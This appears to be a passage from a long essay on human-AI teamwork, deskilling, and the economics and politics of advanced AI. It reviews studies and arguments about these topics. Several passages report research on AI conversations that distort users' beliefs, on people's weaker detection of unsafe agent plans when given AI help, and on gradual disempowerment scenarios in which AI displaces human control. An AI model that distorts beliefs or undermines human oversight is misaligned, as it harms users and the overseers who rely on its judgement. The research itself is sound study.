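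The study's counts imply that CORA alone would have scored 87.5%, higher than the doctors who used it, even though their result looks like a success for augmentation. The doctors gave the right final answer in 31 of the 92 cases CORA got wrong (*d* ≈ 0.34) and a wrong one in 67 of the 644 cases it got right (*f* ≈ 0.10). They were about 3.2 times as likely to correct an error as to reject a right answer, but they would have needed to be more than 7 times as likely to improve on CORA. Most of the loss came from doctors who started with a wrong answer and kept it after seeing CORA's right one.

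Doctors were more likely to give up their own answer, right or wrong, when they thought a citation supported CORA's. When the doctor was wrong and CORA was right, doctors switched to its answer 77% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't. When the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, doctors kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases without an apparently supportive citation, but in only 8 of 23 with one. Citations are supposed to help people check an AI, but here they often seem to have persuaded people instead.

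### Knowing when to ask a person

A team could avoid some of these losses by asking the person only when the AI is likely to be wrong. Two studies from 2026 tested this with paid online participants, and both found that AI was bad at identifying those cases.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception. The model scored 68.9% alone. Using people's answers when the model seemed unsure raised accuracy to only 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model was often just as confident when it was wrong. The researchers also showed people the model's two most likely answers to the questions it was least sure about. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%, but mainly because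 people adopted right answers, not because they rejected wrong ones.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) chose tasks that are difficult for AI, such as judging whether a chatbot was lying or whether an agent's plan was dangerous. Anthropic's Sonnet model scored 65.3%, and the majority answer of three people scored 62.5%. The model and the people made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which answer to trust would have scored 78%. The researchers tried 260 ways of combining the answers, but on average even the best one for each task did slightly worse than the better of the two alone.

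Help from AI also made people's mistakes more like the AI's. On questions Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time working alone, but only 20.6% of the time after seeing three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short argument. They did better on questions Sonnet got right, but their overall accuracy fell slightly, to 61.7%.

People did better with a different kind of help, in which Google's Gemini split each question into parts that they could answer or correct. They also became worse at catching the AI's errors, but they made up for it by rejecting fewer of its right answers, and scored 64.5%, about one percentage point above Gemini alone. The margin is too small to show that the method would work elsewhere.

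### What the tests leave out

Someone who wants to keep doctors in charge can object that the tests give AI too much help. The cases in Goh and colleagues' trial were written summaries, so other doctors had already questioned and examined the patients and decided what to include. A real patient might say she takes no medicine, and then her daughter arrives with a bag of pills. A doctor who sees the bag can correct a mistake an AI would have made from the written record. Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to justify diagnosis by AI without a doctor.

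This is a good objection to replacing doctors because of a test score, but it depends on what AI can currently do. If AI becomes good at questioning patients and their families, the doctor's advantage will shrink. The objection is also stronger for some jobs than others. A doctor often has information that the AI lacks, but someone who checks an insurance claim using the same file as the AI may not.

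Experiments can also exclude the tasks where teams are most useful. Vaccaro and colleagues could include only tasks that people and AI had each attempted alone, but some tasks may need both. *CentaurEval* uses coding problems designed to require a person's reasoning and an AI's speed. AI models alone solved under 1% of them, and people alone about 19%. This suggests that such problems exist, but not that they are common, because these were designed to need both.

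### Testing the team

Teams of people and AI might also do badly because hardly anyone designs AI for them. Developers mostly test models alone, so they improve whatever raises those scores. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, also want researchers to test teams, because they think current tests push developers towards replacing people.

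A centaur evaluation tests a person and an AI working as a team. It specifies who takes part, what the person and the AI can see and do, and how to score the result. It also records how much computing power and human time the team uses. Researchers then compare the team with the person alone and with the AI alone, and calculate how much an extra minute of human time adds. In a hospital, this could show that spending ten minutes of a doctor's time on the hardest cases improves the results, while having the doctor look quickly at every case makes them worse.

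Centaur evaluations, which test people working with AI, are slower and more expensive than running a model on a list of questions, and their results may be out of date when the next model appears. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson were still preparing their own evaluations. The tests might also show that the person adds nothing, which isn't the result their supporters want.

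Some evidence suggests that better design helps. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues can't tell whether the division of labour caused this, since those experiments may have differed in other ways. Dividing the work can also save time. In *A human-LLM collaborative annotation approach for screening articles*, researchers looking for reports of cancer trials combined a language model's labels with human checks, which cut the number of articles people had to label by about 80%. Such a team can be worth having even if it is no more accurate than the AI alone, but it needs far fewer people.

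### When some errors are much worse than others

A person who lowers average accuracy may still be worth keeping if she prevents the worst errors. In the earlier example, the person working with the AI that is right 90% of the time fixes 30 answers in every 1,000 and makes 45 correct ones wrong. She does more good than harm if the errors she fixes are on average more than one and a half times as bad as the ones she introduces. For example, if she oversees an AI agent that makes payments for a family, wrongly blocking a payment means someone has to make a phone call, but stopping a transfer to a fraudster may protect the family's savings.

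This defence doesn't apply to the radiologist who overruled a better AI, because a cancer she misses by overruling it may be as serious as one she catches that it missed. The defence is also weaker when the AI is better. If the AI were right 99% of the time and the person's habits stayed the same, the errors she fixed would have to be more than sixteen times as bad as the ones she introduced for the defence to hold.

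People have one advantage over a second AI in checking an AI's answers. Shi and colleagues found that two AI models shared more of their mistakes with each other than either shared with people. Someone who chose between one model's answers and people's, and always picked the right answer when either had it, would have been right on 78% to 79% of the test questions. Choosing the same way between the two models would have been right on 75%. A company that replaced its human reviewers with another model would therefore risk missing some errors that people would have caught.

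But a person is useful as a safeguard only if she recognises the dangerous cases. When Shi and colleagues showed people detailed plans for unsafe actions by an AI agent, people working alone judged 89.7% of them correctly, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of AI help. The researchers caution that these comparisons don't prove the help caused the decline. People with AI help also became better at recognising safe plans, but that doesn't make up for the decline if their job is to stop unsafe ones.

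## Does handing over tasks weaken people's own abilities?

People who let AI do nearly all of their work may lose the ability to catch its errors, or never develop that ability. A person and an AI that do well together today could therefore do worse in ten years, even if the AI stays the same.

### Four effects

People often use "deskilling" for four different effects. A student who has AI translate her Spanish homework may never learn Spanish. A professional translator who lets AI write her drafts for ten years may lose her fluency. A translator who expects an AI's draft to be right may check it carelessly, although she could still translate the text well herself. A reader who asks AI whether each new novel is any good may stop forming her own opinions.

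*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the loss of a skill, and of these four people only the professional fits that definition. Her loss is the easiest to notice, because she would do worse on a test than she used to. The student has no earlier score to compare with. The Friday translator might do better as soon as someone told her the AI was off. The reader's loss is the hardest to measure, because there is no agreed answer to whether a novel is good.

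### Learning mathematics with AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on learning, which took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes took part, over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost. Some students practised mathematics with one of two AI tools, and others practised without either. "GPT Base" worked like ordinary ChatGPT. "GPT Tutor" used the same model, GPT-4, but its instructions told it to give hints instead of answers and included the correct solutions, so it made fewer mistakes.

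During practice, students with GPT Base got grades 48% higher than students without AI, and those with GPT Tutor got grades 127% higher. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had it. GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm, but its users' advantage in practice didn't carry over. Practice grades therefore overstated how much students had learned with either tool. Students who used AI also overestimated their own learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

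The experiment covered only a few lessons at one school, so it can't show whether the losses would have lasted. GPT Tutor was also more accurate than GPT Base, which may explain some of the benefit that people usually attribute to its hints.

A much larger study suggests that the losses can grow over time. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. The students started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in scores between those who had started and those who hadn't. Homework scores rose by 18%, and homework time fell by 30%. But scores in monthly exams taken without AI fell by 20% within six months. Scores in the entrance exams for high school and college fell by 18% and 24%, and the full loss appeared only after about two years.

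About 80% of the AI users finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks for it, which suggests they were copying answers. This group accounted for most of the losses. Students who used AI but spent about as long on homework as non-users lost little.

However, these students chose for themselves whether to use AI. A boy who is losing interest in school may both copy his homework from a chatbot and stop revising, so his exam results would fall partly for reasons unrelated to AI. Students who kept working on their homework may have been more conscientious to begin with. The students also reported their own AI use, and all lived in one county, according to The Decoder. The study is therefore weaker evidence about causes than the Turkish experiment, but much better evidence about what happens when students use ordinary chatbots at home for years.

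### AI that teaches

AI can also help people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people who practised four areas of mathematics. Those given help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, while those given no help improved by 1.85%. Help written by human tutors produced somewhat smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference could be due to chance. The experiment shows that AI's explanations can be better than none, which is useful for a student with nobody to ask, but not that they are better than a teacher's.

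In another randomised trial, cited in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026), AI tutoring outperformed active learning in class, which is a harder comparison. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* studied AI-supported mentoring of disadvantaged students. The AI was barred from giving answers and instead asked students about their strategies. The paper concludes that AI used this way can help students manage their own learning.

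The choice of model may matter less than such rules. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no reliable difference between older and newer versions of ChatGPT. That could change as models improve, but they will also write better homework for students who don't want to learn.

### Programmers learning a new tool

Adults at work have less time to learn and more reason to finish quickly. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could ask an assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI.

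The programmers with AI scored about 50% on average, and those without it about 65%. The AI group finished only slightly faster, a difference that could be due to chance, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was largest for debugging, or finding out why code fails. The programmers without AI had practised this more, since they typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group.

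Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant:

| What the programmers did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
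| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who asked only about concepts learned about as much as the average person without AI. Those who kept asking AI to fix their code learned the least and took the longest, so more time with the assistant didn't by itself improve learning. But these groups were tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the AI, so perhaps the better programmers asked better questions and would have done well anyway.

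The whole session took about an hour, and the programmers had no reason to remember Trio the next day. Even so, the researchers struggled to stop people from using AI. In an early trial, 35% of those told not to use it did so anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. Employers who want staff to practise without AI may also struggle, since some people used it even when they were being paid to go without it for an hour.

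Two later experiments examined what learners hand over to AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used logic puzzles and varied the cost of asking AI for help. People asked more often when help cost less, and those who asked did worse after the AI was taken away. But their later skill depended more on how much reasoning they had done themselves than on how often they had asked. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), learners had to ask explicitly for a complete answer, and fewer than 40% of those with AI and no further intervention ever did. Unlike earlier studies, this experiment didn't find that learning with AI led to weaker performance afterwards. Having to ask may have made people try first, although the researchers didn't set out to test that.

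### Doctors after AI arrived

Relying on AI may keep learners from acquiring a skill, and it may also weaken skills that experts already have. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and used it in only some procedures. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

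The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

It is hard to know how much of the drop the AI caused. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients may have differed in ways the researchers didn't record. The doctors may also have been in more of a hurry, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the number of advanced adenomas found per procedure didn't fall significantly, which is odd if the doctors had become worse at finding them.

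The results with the AI switched on give another reason for doubt. In those procedures, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also lower than before the AI was introduced, though that difference could be due to chance. The decline was smaller than in procedures without AI, as expected if doctors had lost skill but the AI was helping them. But a change in the patients or the workload would also have lowered detection rates both with and without AI.

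Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost a skill. They had nearly 28 years' experience on average, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment on breast X-rays in which doctors detected less when they expected help from AI. If the problem is attention, a hospital might solve it by reminding doctors that the AI is off, whereas doctors who had lost the skill would need retraining.

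*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a longer study, suggests the opposite. It followed doctors at a single centre from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of the examination rooms. An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring. The study was observational, like the Polish one, and left out examinations by novices, who may be most at risk. In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov warn that trainees who always have AI may never develop the skill.

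### Asking AI what to think

Schools and clinics can test whether someone finds the right answer, but personal decisions, such as whether to leave a husband, have no answer to look up. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for people handing over such judgements, using AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers, including Sharma, worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

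The researchers searched for conversations that could lead someone to believe something false, adopt the AI's moral verdicts instead of reaching their own, or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might seriously distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). But at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

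In some of these conversations, people asked what to say to a partner or a date, sent the AI's words almost unchanged and came back for the next message. A few regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". No one could have spotted the problem in time from users' ratings, because people rated potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than average and gave low ratings mainly when they had already acted on the advice and regretted it. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was due to changes in the models or in the users.

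The study shows that people ask AI to make personal judgements for them, but it doesn't show that they become worse at making their own. The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow anyone over time, and they had no comparison with people who don't use AI. For example, someone who asks Claude how to answer her ex-husband might otherwise have asked her sister, who could have given worse advice.

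### The calculator argument

Even if people do lose skills, the loss seems harmless when a machine reliably does what the skill was for. People have lost many skills before, usually without regret. Few adults can work out a square root by hand, because a calculator does it faster and they have better things to learn. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a sailor with GPS, who can forget how to navigate by the stars without having less control over her life.

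This is a good argument about many skills, and it explains why a low quiz score isn't always a problem. A programmer who will use Trio once has little reason to master it, and she may sensibly spend the time on something else. But the argument assumes that the machine is reliable and available when she needs it, and that she already knows what she wants from it.

To check a machine's work, people need some skill at the task themselves. A calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, but people press the wrong keys. Someone who types 31.2 × 48 instead of 312 × 48 gets 1,497.6. She can notice the mistake without doing the exact multiplication in her head, but she needs to be able to estimate that the answer should be near 300 × 50, or 15,000. AI also makes mistakes of its own, so its users need more of the original skill. The large gap in debugging scores therefore matters more than forgetting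 some of Trio's commands would.

People can rely on experts to check AI's work, just as most airline passengers rely on engineers to check that a wing is sound. But experts start as beginners, and if AI does all the beginners' work, a profession could run out of experts about thirty years later, even if no current expert forgets anything. If AI becomes so reliable that human checks no longer find any errors, people can stop checking, but they would still need an independent way to establish that it had become that reliable.

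In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots lost control, and all 228 people on board died. Fortune (2025) compared the Polish result to overreliance on automation in aviation. The risk of relying on a machine depends on how often it fails and how soon someone must take over. A pilot has only minutes, while a shopkeeper whose calculator breaks has time to borrow another.

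AI can improve results overall even if it makes people worse at working without it. Suppose the Polish doctors' decline from 28.4% to 22.4% was entirely due to lost skill, and that AI adds 8.1 percentage points to the original rate, the average gain in the randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite. The doctors would then find adenomas in 36.5% of patients with AI and 22.4% without it. Patients as a group would be better off than before as long as the AI was on in more than about 43% of procedures. But this depends on the AI helping that much. The clinics' own figure with AI was only 25.3%, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a trial in ordinary practice that found no benefit from this class of AI.

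**Deciding what to want.** The man with the raised PSA result has to decide which he minds more, the risks of a biopsy or the risk of missing a cancer. An AI that knew him well might predict his choice correctly, but its prediction would rest on choices he had already made. If he had let AI make such choices for years, there would be less of his own judgement to predict. Unlike a calculator's answer, the right choice here depends partly on what he comes to care about, and he may find that out only by thinking it through.

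Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself. A man who has thought about a choice, doesn't mind either way, and tells the AI to choose has made a decision. But if he can't say which outcomes he would object to, he can't tell whether the AI has chosen well for him.

### Better design or less delegation

Good design protects a skill largely by limiting how much people delegate, at least while they are learning. GPT Tutor did much less harm than GPT Base, and the programmers who asked for explanations learned more than those who asked only for code. In both cases, the people who fared better still did much of the thinking, so neither result shows that delegating to a well-designed AI is harmless.

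This works best where someone controls which tools people use. A teacher can have students use GPT Tutor in class, but at home they can open an ordinary chatbot that gives them the answer. The students in China used popular chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek. When an AI agent does a whole job, its designer has even fewer ways to protect the person's skills, because the person may see only the result.

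Doctors could also maintain their skills by practising without AI, and Levartovsky and Kopylov suggest regular sessions in which they work with it switched off. If the AI does find more adenomas, patients in those sessions are more likely to have one missed. Simulators would avoid that risk where they are realistic enough, as they do for pilots, but hospitals would have to pay doctors for hours in which they treat nobody.

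None of these studies covers a society that delegates nearly everything to AI. Most lasted between an hour and a few months, and the Chinese entrance-exam results suggest that even a year can be too short to show the full effect. Nearly all the participants had learned to read, calculate and argue before AI could do these things for them. The programmers who asked good questions about Trio already knew how to program, whereas a child who has always had AI to do her schoolwork might not know what to ask.

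## Would people keep income, power and purpose?

Even people who kept all their abilities might find that nobody would pay them to work. A job gives most adults an income, some bargaining power and a sense of being useful, and replacing one of these may not replace the other two. A monthly cheque would cover the rent of a man who lost his job to AI, but he could no longer go on strike, and nobody would need his work.

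### What would set wages

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which the supply of computing power keeps growing. With enough computing power, AI in this economy can do every kind of work, including physical work, because it can control machines.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Growth depends on bottleneck work, such as producing food or energy. If the amount of bottleneck work stayed fixed while the rest of the economy grew, its price would rise without limit. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed without holding back growth or making that work ever more expensive. He says it may include crafts, hospitality and the work of academic economists.

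In the model, AI eventually does every type of bottleneck work, because computing power grows and the number of workers doesn't. If people alone repaired power stations, for example, the rest of the economy would outgrow the supply of repairs. Repairs would become so expensive that companies would pay for AI to do them. People might still do some repairs alongside AI, and they might remain the only ones doing some supplementary work.

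A person's wage then depends on the cost of replacing her. If computing can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work for $2, no firm will pay her $30, and her wage will fall towards $2. It won't fall far below that, because firms would rather hire her at $1 an hour than pay $2 for computing.

A worker could earn more if buyers preferred a person. Restrepo treats this preference as raising the cost of replacing her with AI. If an AI therapist needed $60 of computing to satisfy a patient as well as an hour with a person does, a human therapist could charge up to $60 an hour. But she might get much less. In this model, companies leave some jobs that AI could do to people because so many people are available that their wages are below the cost of the computing. Such jobs could be stable, but their pay wouldn't rise.

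If all work is bottleneck work, the economy's output eventually becomes:

output = *A* × (*Q* + *C*)

Here *Q* is the amount of computing power, *C* is the amount needed to replace everyone's labour, and *A* is what one unit produces. Before AGI, extra computing power could make workers more productive and so raise their wages. In this equation, it only adds its own output to theirs. Workers' share of income is *C* / (*Q* + *C*), which falls towards zero as *Q* grows.

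For example, if *C* is 200 and *Q* is 800, workers receive 20% of all income. If *Q* grows to 8,000, they receive about 2.4%, and at 80,000 they receive about 0.25%. Their wages haven't fallen, but almost all the new income has gone to the owners of the computing power.

### Whether workers would gain

Restrepo also argues that total wages would buy at least as much as they did before AGI. If a few typical workers moved to an island without AI and produced things in the old way, they would earn what they used to earn. They would be better off there if the AI economy paid them less, so competition should keep their pay at least that high. If the bookkeeper were typical, her $2 would have to buy as much as $30 once did. This could happen because AI would make most of what she buys much cheaper.

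But the islanders would need land, energy and minerals, and in reality AI companies would bid for these too. An hour's wage of $2 might buy more legal advice than $30 does now, but not cover a night in a rented room. Restrepo accepts that scarce resources undermine his conclusion about wages, but answers that wages and the income from such resources would still rise combined. Landlords would benefit more from this than tenants.

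*Discussion*, a response to Restrepo by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), argues that the gain to workers is much less certain. Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation, but today's workers already benefit from computers. Full automation could therefore leave them richer than their great-grandparents but poorer than they are now. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of workers' jobs. They also warn that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to pay workers less than their work is worth.

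The transition could be hard even if workers gained in the end. If computing power is scarce, companies automate gradually and people have time to move to other tasks. If it is plentiful and companies are waiting for AI to learn a task, they can automate that task as soon as a new model can do it. A court interpreter might earn more each year while AI did everything else in the courtroom, then lose most of her pay within months once a model could interpret.

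### Which paid work might remain

Economists often reassure workers with the theory of comparative advantage. Daniel Susskind, an economist who studies the future of work, explains it by imagining that the footballer Lionel Messi is also the world's fastest knitter. Messi should still play football, because he would lose an hour's football income for every hour he knitted. Slower knitters therefore keep their work. Similarly, even if AI were better than people at everything, it could be efficient to leave some tasks to people.

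Susskind points out that the theory doesn't show those tasks would pay enough to live on. A knitter who makes one scarf a day can't live on scarves that sell for $2. In Restrepo's model, AI also differs from Messi because its owners can keep adding computing power until it can both play football and knit.

Susskind thinks people may also keep some jobs because buyers prefer them. Some value an object, such as a hand-tailored suit, more because a person made it. Spectators want to see what a human body or mind can achieve, which is why chess has survived chess computers. A dying patient may want someone who feels for her, not just something that recognises her distress. But people often overestimate how much a job depends on empathy. Many customers liked their accountant and still switched to tax software, because they wanted a completed tax return.

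Some people believe that a person should do certain tasks, such as sentencing. Susskind thinks that as AI improves, this belief will survive only if it rests on principle.

The preference for human work can change too. Concertgoers may come to admire AI's music because no single person could have written it. And a preference for people doesn't always create many jobs. Chess fans, for example, watch only a few dozen top players. Nursing, teaching and hospitality could employ far more people, but only if patients, parents and diners could pay, or a government paid for them.

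### Sharing the income

If wages made up 1% of all income, most people would need another source. Restrepo mentions a universal income, which Musk also wants. Alternatively, governments could treat computing power as a public resource, like land or oil, and share the returns.

Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an investment fund built on oil revenue. In 2024 each person received $1,702, which is not enough to live on. Norway's much larger fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. The government aims to spend about 3% of it a year, or roughly $9,000 per person, on public services rather than cheques. A similar fund could replace wages only if it owned a far larger share of the economy, or if the economy grew enormously. In Restrepo's model the economy does grow that much, so a fund that bought its shares early could eventually pay everyone well.

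People could also own shares individually, which would make them less dependent on politicians, but some would sell their shares too cheaply or lose them to fraud. Unlike a worker who loses her savings, someone who has lived only on dividends may have no way to earn the money back. The government could forbid people to sell, as Alaska in effect does by holding the fund itself, but then it would be managing their wealth for them.

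None of these schemes automatically helps people in countries with few data centres. Kenya's government can't tax a company's computers in Texas, and American voters may not want to share US tax revenue with Kenya.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

Brynjolfsson's worry about employers who no longer need workers also applies to other institutions. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies without any sudden revolt by AI. Their argument is roughly this:

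1. Governments, companies and other institutions serve people partly because they need people's labour, taxes and consent.
2. AI will provide a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role.
3. Competition will push institutions to use it.
4. So institutions will have less reason to serve people, and people will have less power to make them.

Each loss could make the others worse. If a government got most of its revenue from AI companies, it would have more reason to please them than to please its voters. The companies could use AI-written news and entertainment to persuade voters that handing over more decisions to AI was sensible. Voters who relied on AI to understand politics might find it hard to disagree.

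Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), which compares AI to oil. A government funded by taxes on wages gains from having healthy, educated citizens who can earn more, but one funded by oil doesn't need them, and in many oil-rich countries ordinary people have stayed poor. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect because oil runs out and its owners still need workers and soldiers, while AI could replace both and keep improving. A parent might want a human teacher for her son, but the government would have less reason to fund his school.

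Oman and Equatorial Guinea show that oil income allows such governments to neglect their people but doesn't force them to. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had one autocratic ruler throughout. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109.

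Fear of revolt is one reason some Gulf monarchs shared their wealth. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would restrain a ruler who had AI surveillance and armed drones. They put more hope in the example of Norway, which was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil. They also want developers to build technology that keeps people economically useful, much as supporters of pro-worker AI do.

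### Who would still be in control

Pensioners have kept their votes and pensions for decades though no employer needs them, which is a good reason to doubt that people need jobs to have power. But pensioners have allies in workers, who pay taxes and expect to retire one day. If nobody worked, pensioners would lose those allies, and everyone would depend on taxes paid by the owners of the machines.

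Governments collect taxes by force, so they wouldn't have to rely on the owners' generosity. A democracy could therefore support people who don't work, as long as it controlled that force. Today's governments depend on soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders in a way that armed robots might not. In August 1991, Soviet commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempted coup collapsed within days.

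Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes two ways democracy might survive general-purpose AI. Governments could insist that AI systems obey them instead of the companies that built them. Or many companies and institutions could have powerful AI, so that no group was strong enough to overthrow the government. Voters might then support wealth taxes they reject now, because the economy would no longer need rich investors to grow. Both depend on what governments do before the most capable systems exist, since a company that already controlled such a system might not give it up.

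The main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is that if AI did what its controllers wanted, the leaders of the most powerful states and AI companies should be able to keep control. Ordinary people might lose their influence, but it would go to a small group of people, not to AI.

Some defenders of Kulveit and colleagues' argument reply that leaders can keep their titles without keeping their power. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, but he doesn't set the rates or decide how to spend the money. A president might similarly approve thousands of AI-drafted decisions a week and influence almost none of them. Critics answer that British kings knew they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war to keep his, and Parliament's side beheaded him in 1649. If AI took power from today's leaders in the same way, the takeover would be open, not gradual.

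The dispute makes little difference to the bookkeeper, who has lost her influence either to forty executives or to their software. But it matters a great deal for what people should do, because of Aguirre's dilemma. More obedient AI would help prevent rule by software, but it could make rule by forty executives easier.

In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) criticises these gradual scenarios for leaving out conflict. They describe trends that reinforce one another but hardly any resistance that would slow them. He adds that people act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. If enough customers fear that a healthy bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Similarly, fear of AGI could cause strikes, new laws or unrest before anyone builds it.

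In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI. Their success supports Jedlička's claim that people will resist. But the strike worked only because the studios needed writers, so it also supports Kulveit and colleagues' first premise. Workers who want a share of the machines or a say in how companies use them therefore have a better chance of getting it now than after full automation.

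### What happens when people stop working

Restrepo ends his paper by describing how workers would no longer be needed, a loss that money and votes might not repair. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI, he writes, "we would not be missed." Thompson and colleagues add that people may want more fulfilling work as they get richer, so full automation could take away something they increasingly value.

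Researchers have studied people who lost their jobs, retired, won lotteries or received regular payments, but not a rich society in which no one needs to work.

*Unemployment Impairs Mental Health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined the results of hundreds of studies and found psychological problems in 34% of unemployed people, compared with 16% of people with jobs. Studies that followed the same people over time suggest that losing a job causes part of this difference.

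But unemployed people also lose income and may feel ashamed, and neither would have to happen in a rich society where nobody worked. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, found that unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they retired. They had no job before or after, so a likely explanation is that nobody expects a retired person to have one. Andrew Clark found in British data that unemployment hurts people less when more of those around them are unemployed.

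Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory closed during the Depression, is a less hopeful case. Nearly every family lost its wages, so unemployment was normal. Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that people borrowed about half as many library books in 1931 as in 1929, even though they had more free time and the library had stopped charging for loans. However, the villagers were very poor, and worry may have kept them from reading.

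*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports a more recent experiment that separated work from income among 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. The researchers gave some refugees paid work, gave others the same amount of money without work, and compared both groups with a third. Work improved well-being substantially more than money alone, and 66% of those who worked were willing to continue for a time without pay. This is the best evidence here that work matters for more than the wage. But a refugee camp offers few other ways to spend a day, so the work might have helped less in a town with clubs, colleges and friends.

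People may need only a little work to get its mental health benefits. *A Shorter Working Week for Everyone* (Kamerāde and colleagues, 2019) followed 71,113 British adults. When people without a job began working for up to eight hours a week, their risk of mental health problems fell by about 30% on average. Working longer brought no clear further benefit. Perhaps a society could share out a small amount of remaining work, although people who only want a part-time job may differ from people who want none.

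Studies of retirement have mixed results. *Does Retirement Improve Health and Life Satisfaction?* (Gorry, Gorry and Slavov, 2018) found that retirement improved both health and life satisfaction among Americans. But *The Mortality Effects of Retirement* (Fitzpatrick and Moore, 2018) found that American men's death rate rises by about 2% just after they turn 62, when they can first claim a state pension and many stop working. In any case, someone who retires after forty years can feel that she has done her share, unlike a twenty-year-old who never expects to work.

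Lottery winners mostly keep working. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues found in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017) that Swedish winners reduced their yearly earnings by only about 1% of the prize, or about $1,000 a year for a $100,000 prize. Three of the same researchers found in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020) that large prizes made people more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, with smaller effects on happiness and mental health. Unearned money therefore doesn't seem to ruin people's lives. But most prizes are too small to live on forever, and winners can keep a job in which others still need them.

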